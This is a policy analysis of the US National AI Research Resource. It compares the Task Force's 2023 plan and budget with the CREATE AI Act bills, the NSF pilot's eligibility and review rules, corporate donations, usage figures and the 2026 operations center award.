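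The Task Force's benchmark also suggests a funding shortfall. The Task Force examined one agency's spending on advanced computing from fiscal year 2016 to 2021 and adjusted for requests that exceeded supply. It concluded that about 19,000 users would have needed more than $1 billion, or $53 million per 1,000 users. At that rate, 150,000 users would need almost $8 billion over six years. The $2.25 billion for resource providers would support about 42,000 users, fewer than the 50,000 planned for the opening.

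Falling prices could explain part of this gap, since newer GPUs do more work per hour. CSET estimated that the trial's roughly 29,000 GPUs, together with its other processors, had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s, the chip that succeeded the A100. But the Task Force wrote that its budget did not account for falling GPU prices. It also assumed that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing research computers, so it could not rely on students needing less. It did not specify which GPU its node-hours referred to. Russell Wald of Stanford HAI said he would have liked more nuance about the types of computing offered.

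The American Institute of Physics reported that Representative Scott Franklin asked at a later hearing how Congress should determine whether the $2.6 billion total was appropriate. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who had co-chaired the Task Force, replied that the key signs of the trial's success would be the number of underserved researchers it reached and the variety of their projects. Congress could not use these measures to determine whether each researcher had enough computing.

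If the budget had bought fewer hours than planned, the Operating Entity would have had to admit fewer users, give each one less or restrict the largest projects. The small-request route could not have supplied the planned average of 1,000 node-hours per user. At $2.50 per node-hour, a $1,000 startup allocation buys only 400, and a class would have had to share them. Anyone who needed the average amount would have had to get credits from an agency, write a full proposal or pay.

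Peer reviewers' time would have been limited too. The users in the Task Force's benchmark worked on about 2,300 projects, roughly eight people per project. At the same ratio, 150,000 users would have about 18,000 projects. Even if just a quarter of those needed peer review each year, the quarterly panels would have had to judge more than 1,100 proposals at a time, about eight times as many as INCITE's reviewers assessed over four months.

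## The bills, the pilot and the operations center, 2023–2026

Four senators turned much of the Task Force's draft law into a bill in 2023. NSF opened a small pilot of the NAIRR in January 2024, before any bill had become law. The pilot kept most of the Task Force's eligibility rules but replaced much of its system for dividing computing time.

### The CREATE AI Act

In July 2023, U.S. Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2023*. They kept the draft law's list of eligible organizations almost unchanged, along with its waiver for startups backed by venture capital. The list still left out state, local and Tribal agencies, although the directors of NSF and the White House science office could have added them as a new category.

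The senators added an exclusion that was not in the draft law's eligibility section. It would have barred anyone who worked for the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or was authorized to act on its behalf, from using the NAIRR. It would not have barred a Chinese graduate student at a US university merely because of citizenship.

The senators also restricted paid access. The Task Force would have let people who did not qualify for free access pay for it, but the bill's fee clause allowed only eligible users to buy more access (*CREATE AI Act of 2023*, 2023, copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). An engineer at a large technology company would therefore have had no access unless the two directors created a category for such companies.

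The bill gave more detail than the Task Force on which subjects to favor, but less on the procedure for selecting projects. A "significant percentage" of each year's computing would have gone to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security or the trustworthiness of AI. These projects would also have had priority when demand exceeded supply, so a study of whether hiring software discriminates would have ranked ahead of an equally good study of protein structure. The Task Force had suggested a reserve for trustworthy AI in its interim report, but neither it nor the senators gave a figure. Under-resourced colleges would have had no such advantage, because the senators mentioned groups underrepresented in science only in the bill's aims and its outreach duties.

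The senators left out the draft law's clause tying the level of review to the value or type of resource, as well as the quarterly public list that would have named every researcher and student. The Operating Entity could have adopted either practice on its own. The bill specified no budget, so passing it would not have committed Congress to the Task Force's $2.6 billion.

The House Science Committee advanced the bill in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a new version in March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) describes it as similar to the old one apart from one new section. The four senators reintroduced their version on April 29, 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research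 Resource*. In June, the House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0, with technical changes and an amendment to make NAIRR resources work together.

Obernolte also included the NAIRR in a much larger draft bill with Representative Lori Trahan. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would have written the resource into law and overridden many state AI laws. The override is far more contentious than a shared computing service, so the draft gave the NAIRR a second, harder route through Congress.

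The full House had not voted on the CREATE AI Act by early September 2026, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). If the bill does not become law before the next Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who may apply to the pilot

The NAIRR Pilot began with a call for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with applications due by March 1, 2024. It opened to applicants in other fields later. *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* gave projects six months to finish. Of the first 35 projects, 27 used machines funded by NSF and eight used Department of Energy systems, according to NCSA, a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois.

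NSF and its partners opened a continuous call in May 2024 and extended projects to 12 months. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, the version of the call on the website of Argonne National Laboratory's computing center, lists the same kinds of eligible organizations as chapter 2 of the Task Force's report. The list includes the state, local and Tribal agencies that the draft law and the 2023 bill omitted. Startups and small businesses need a federal grant, as the Task Force wanted, but the call does not specify which program must award it.

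*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) states that other organizations, including companies, may also qualify. Only certain resources require US citizenship. Applicants must use an institutional email address, which excludes most independent researchers. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026) gives much the same rules.

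### How the pilot handles requests

| Subject | Task Force's plan | Pilot | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | Academic, non-profit and government bodies, small firms with federal grants | Same list, with possible access for other companies | Follows |
| Citizenship | No general restriction | No general restriction, but some machines require it | Follows |
| First request | About $1,000 for a year, answer in under two weeks | One resource for up to three months, answer within two weeks | Changes |
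| Research request | Full proposal, quarterly panels | Three pages, roughly monthly review | Changes |
| Class | Could use the small first request | Separate three-page proposal | Changes |
| Unit | Common credits | Units of each machine or service | Drops |
| Agency-driven track | Agencies award credits up to a cap | One central application system | Drops |
| Purchases | Allowed if capacity remains | No purchase option among the request types | Drops |
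| Public project list | Names every participant | Names the project leader | Changes |

A research applicant describes the project's goal, the computing and technical support it needs, and the team's experience. At least two volunteer reviewers judge the proposal. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then assigns successful projects to machines, and it can grant less than the applicant requested or choose a different machine. If a machine is full, the pilot tries to move the project elsewhere, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

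Monthly review may not be faster than the quarterly panels the Task Force planned. Under the May 2024 call, requests that arrived by the 15th were to receive a decision by the end of the month. By September 2025, the limit for notifying winners was three months, according to Michael and Middelkoop, and setting up access took another one to three weeks.

Reviewers consider whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, is ready and feasible, and needs the pilot's resources, and whether the team has relevant experience and a sound estimate of the computing it needs. The last two criteria can favor teams that already have computing resources, because a team that has never had a large machine can't base its estimate on an earlier large run. In a sample proposal that Michael and Middelkoop rated excellent, the team planned 200 training runs and based its estimate on an earlier run that took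 about 500 GPU-hours.

Start-up projects partly solve this problem. An applicant fills in a form, with an optional one-page document, and can use the allocation to measure how long a computation takes before writing a full proposal. The Task Force had imagined that a first request could support a class for a whole semester, but the pilot's version is mainly for testing. Since January 2026, newcomers have also been able to experiment in separate "sandbox" environments, which are open to anyone interested in AI allocations, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*.

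The pilot treats teaching as a separate kind of request. Undergraduate and graduate courses and short training programs qualify, but every teacher and learner must be in the United States. The instructor or an assistant has to provide most of the technical help, which is a burden for colleges with few computing staff.

Michael and Middelkoop's example of a class of 150 students suggests that the Task Force's $1,000 limit was low. The students would need 16,200 hours of ordinary computing and another 3,000 GPU-hours for their final projects. At the 63 cents per GPU-hour that the Task Force's budget implied, the GPU time alone would cost almost $1,900.

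Without a common credit, applicants must state their needs in their chosen provider's units, such as node-hours, terabytes or dollars. One sample applicant asked for $16,000 worth of OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions from users of a public database. Using each provider's own units makes it easy to offer services that have no hourly price, but harder to compare what different projects receive.

The pilot keeps a small part of the agency-driven track. Holders of NSF grants for expanding the pilot's community get an accelerated review when they request computing. But they still apply to the pilot, and no agency has the separate, capped supply of common credits that the Task Force proposed.

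### What the companies contribute

The Task Force planned to pay resource providers $375 million a year. The pilot relies much more on donations. UIDP, which promotes university-industry partnerships, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. The industry figure depends on the prices assigned to donated services.

Companies contribute cloud computing, specialized hardware, software and access to their AI models. In January 2026, researchers could request cloud time from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, or use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud and the Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". All three had also been on pause the previous September. Nvidia and Amazon were still among the 25 outside partners on the pilot's website in May 2026, so being listed there does not mean that researchers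 can currently use a company's computers.

The terms vary by company. Some companies offer Deep Partnerships, in which their staff work closely with selected research teams. Each offer has its own subjects and deadlines. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* describes Microsoft's offer of up to $3.5 million in Azure cloud credits. Applicants had to apply by September 15, 2025, and finish by June 2026. Their projects had to be in drug discovery, new materials or chip design, so a historian studying the effects of AI on work would have been ineligible.

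This gives some support to the 2021 warning by the AI Now Institute and Data & Society that the NAIRR would depend on large technology companies. A donor can pause its service or support only certain subjects. But researchers can avoid the companies by choosing from more than a dozen federally funded machines, and those who want only government resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from private partners.

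### Demand and results

*Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NSF, 2025) reports that the pilot connected more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states with resources in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900, in all 50 states, after two and a half years. The pace therefore almost doubled, from about 22 a month in the first 18 months to about 42 a month in the following year. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners, and it earlier counted 6,000 students.

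If each project had eight users, as in the Task Force's benchmark, the pilot's 900 projects would have about 7,200 users, roughly a seventh of the 50,000 the Task Force wanted at the opening. Those projects accumulated over two and a half years, so fewer people use the pilot at any one time.

When they announced the operations center, NSF and Bruch did not give the number of applications, so their totals do not show how hard it is to win an award. They also did not say how many awards went to minority-serving institutions, less research-intensive colleges or first-time recipients. An outsider could count some of these awards from the pilot's website, which lists each project leader's institution, but could not tell from it whether small colleges rarely apply or are often turned down. Tess deBlanc-Knowles had told Congress to judge the pilot partly by how many underserved researchers it reached,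 which the national totals do not show.

An award may also go unused. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) compared ten programs that give academics access to AI, including the pilot, and found that seven published no measure of use or results. Lavinda also reported waiting 18 days without a substantive answer after asking a university to approve an award of AI software. That is one case from a different program, and the study relied on AI-assisted coding of public documents. The pilot requires progress and final reports, so its managers should know more about use than their public totals show.

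### The operations center

In September 2025, NSF invited proposals for a NAIRR Operations Center (NAIRR-OC) to turn the pilot into a lasting service. A year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Each of the two universities that run these centers had a member on the Task Force.

The pilot's existing teams, which have separate funding, will at first continue to support users and manage the reviews that decide who gets computing time. The NAIRR-OC has 12 months to propose how it would take over this work or share it with them. Any transfer must take at least six months after NSF approves the plan, and NSF expects it to be complete two years into the award, in about September 2028. The pilot's review rules could therefore last for some time, but they may not be permanent.

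Within a year, the center must replace the pilot's website with a single portal where users can apply for resources, compare them and see statistics on who uses them. It must also reach communities that do not yet know about the NAIRR and set up a forum whose users elect their own chair and board.

The NAIRR-OC award averages $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted about $62 million a year for the Operating Entity, almost nine times as much. Neither sum includes the main computers. But the Operating Entity would have run the whole service from the start, for up to 150,000 users, while the NAIRR-OC begins with a narrower job and other teams' budgets cover part of the work.

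The center's budget is less modest relative to the pilot's size. The pilot has recently added about 500 projects a year, so $7 million a year comes to $14,000 per new project. The Task Force's plan implied roughly 18,000 projects, and the Operating Entity would have had about $3,400 for each. The center can probably coordinate a service of the pilot's size, but its award does not pay for the computing that a much larger one would need.

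### Changes in the equity provisions

As part of its early outreach for the pilot, NSF issued a 2024 call for training and classroom projects that encouraged proposals from minority-serving institutions, rural areas, and states and territories in EPSCoR, a program for those that receive little federal research money. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) describes pilot conferences for faculty at historically Black colleges, other minority-serving institutions and community colleges.

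The 2023 bill listed better access for groups underrepresented in science among the NAIRR's purposes. The program description in NSF's 2025 solicitation states the corresponding goal more broadly, as expanding the AI workforce and training new researchers and educators. The operations center must reach "communities not yet informed of or affiliated with the NAIRR", which could include the same colleges but does not specifically mention them.

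NSF also suggested different measures of success. The Task Force wanted demographics and types of institution tracked, but NSF suggested measuring students and researchers served, geographic reach, discoveries, patents and new companies. The center can propose other measures. NSF may fund a separate evaluator but does not commit to doing so in the solicitation.

The pilot still promises equitable access regardless of an institution's size, type or funding. This means equal treatment, and none of the six criteria for research requests gives extra weight to under-resourced colleges. The Task Force's plan didn't give them preference either, so the main changes since 2025 are in outreach and measurement.

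The pilot's focus areas, which reviewers use to judge proposals, have also changed. The 2024 list included climate challenges, privacy-preserving methods and training in the responsible use of AI. By September 2025, the list had no separate entry for any of these and had added automation and "AI interpretability, security and trust". Applicants can propose work outside the list, but it receives secondary consideration.

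In June 2026, the House Science Committee rejected two amendments that would have directed AI education support toward particular types of colleges. One would have written ExpandAI, an NSF program for minority-serving institutions, into law. The other would have allowed up to eight AI centers at community colleges or technical schools. Both amendments concerned a separate education bill, so the votes did not change who could use the NAIRR.

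NSF is now trying to widen access by region. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, in which universities, governments, companies and philanthropies will together provide computing and train people to use it. A college without its own cluster or staff could benefit if a nearby hub offers both. The NAIRR-OC will coordinate with the hubs, but when NSF announced the center, it did not specify whether hub users would apply through the national portal or under each hub's own rules.
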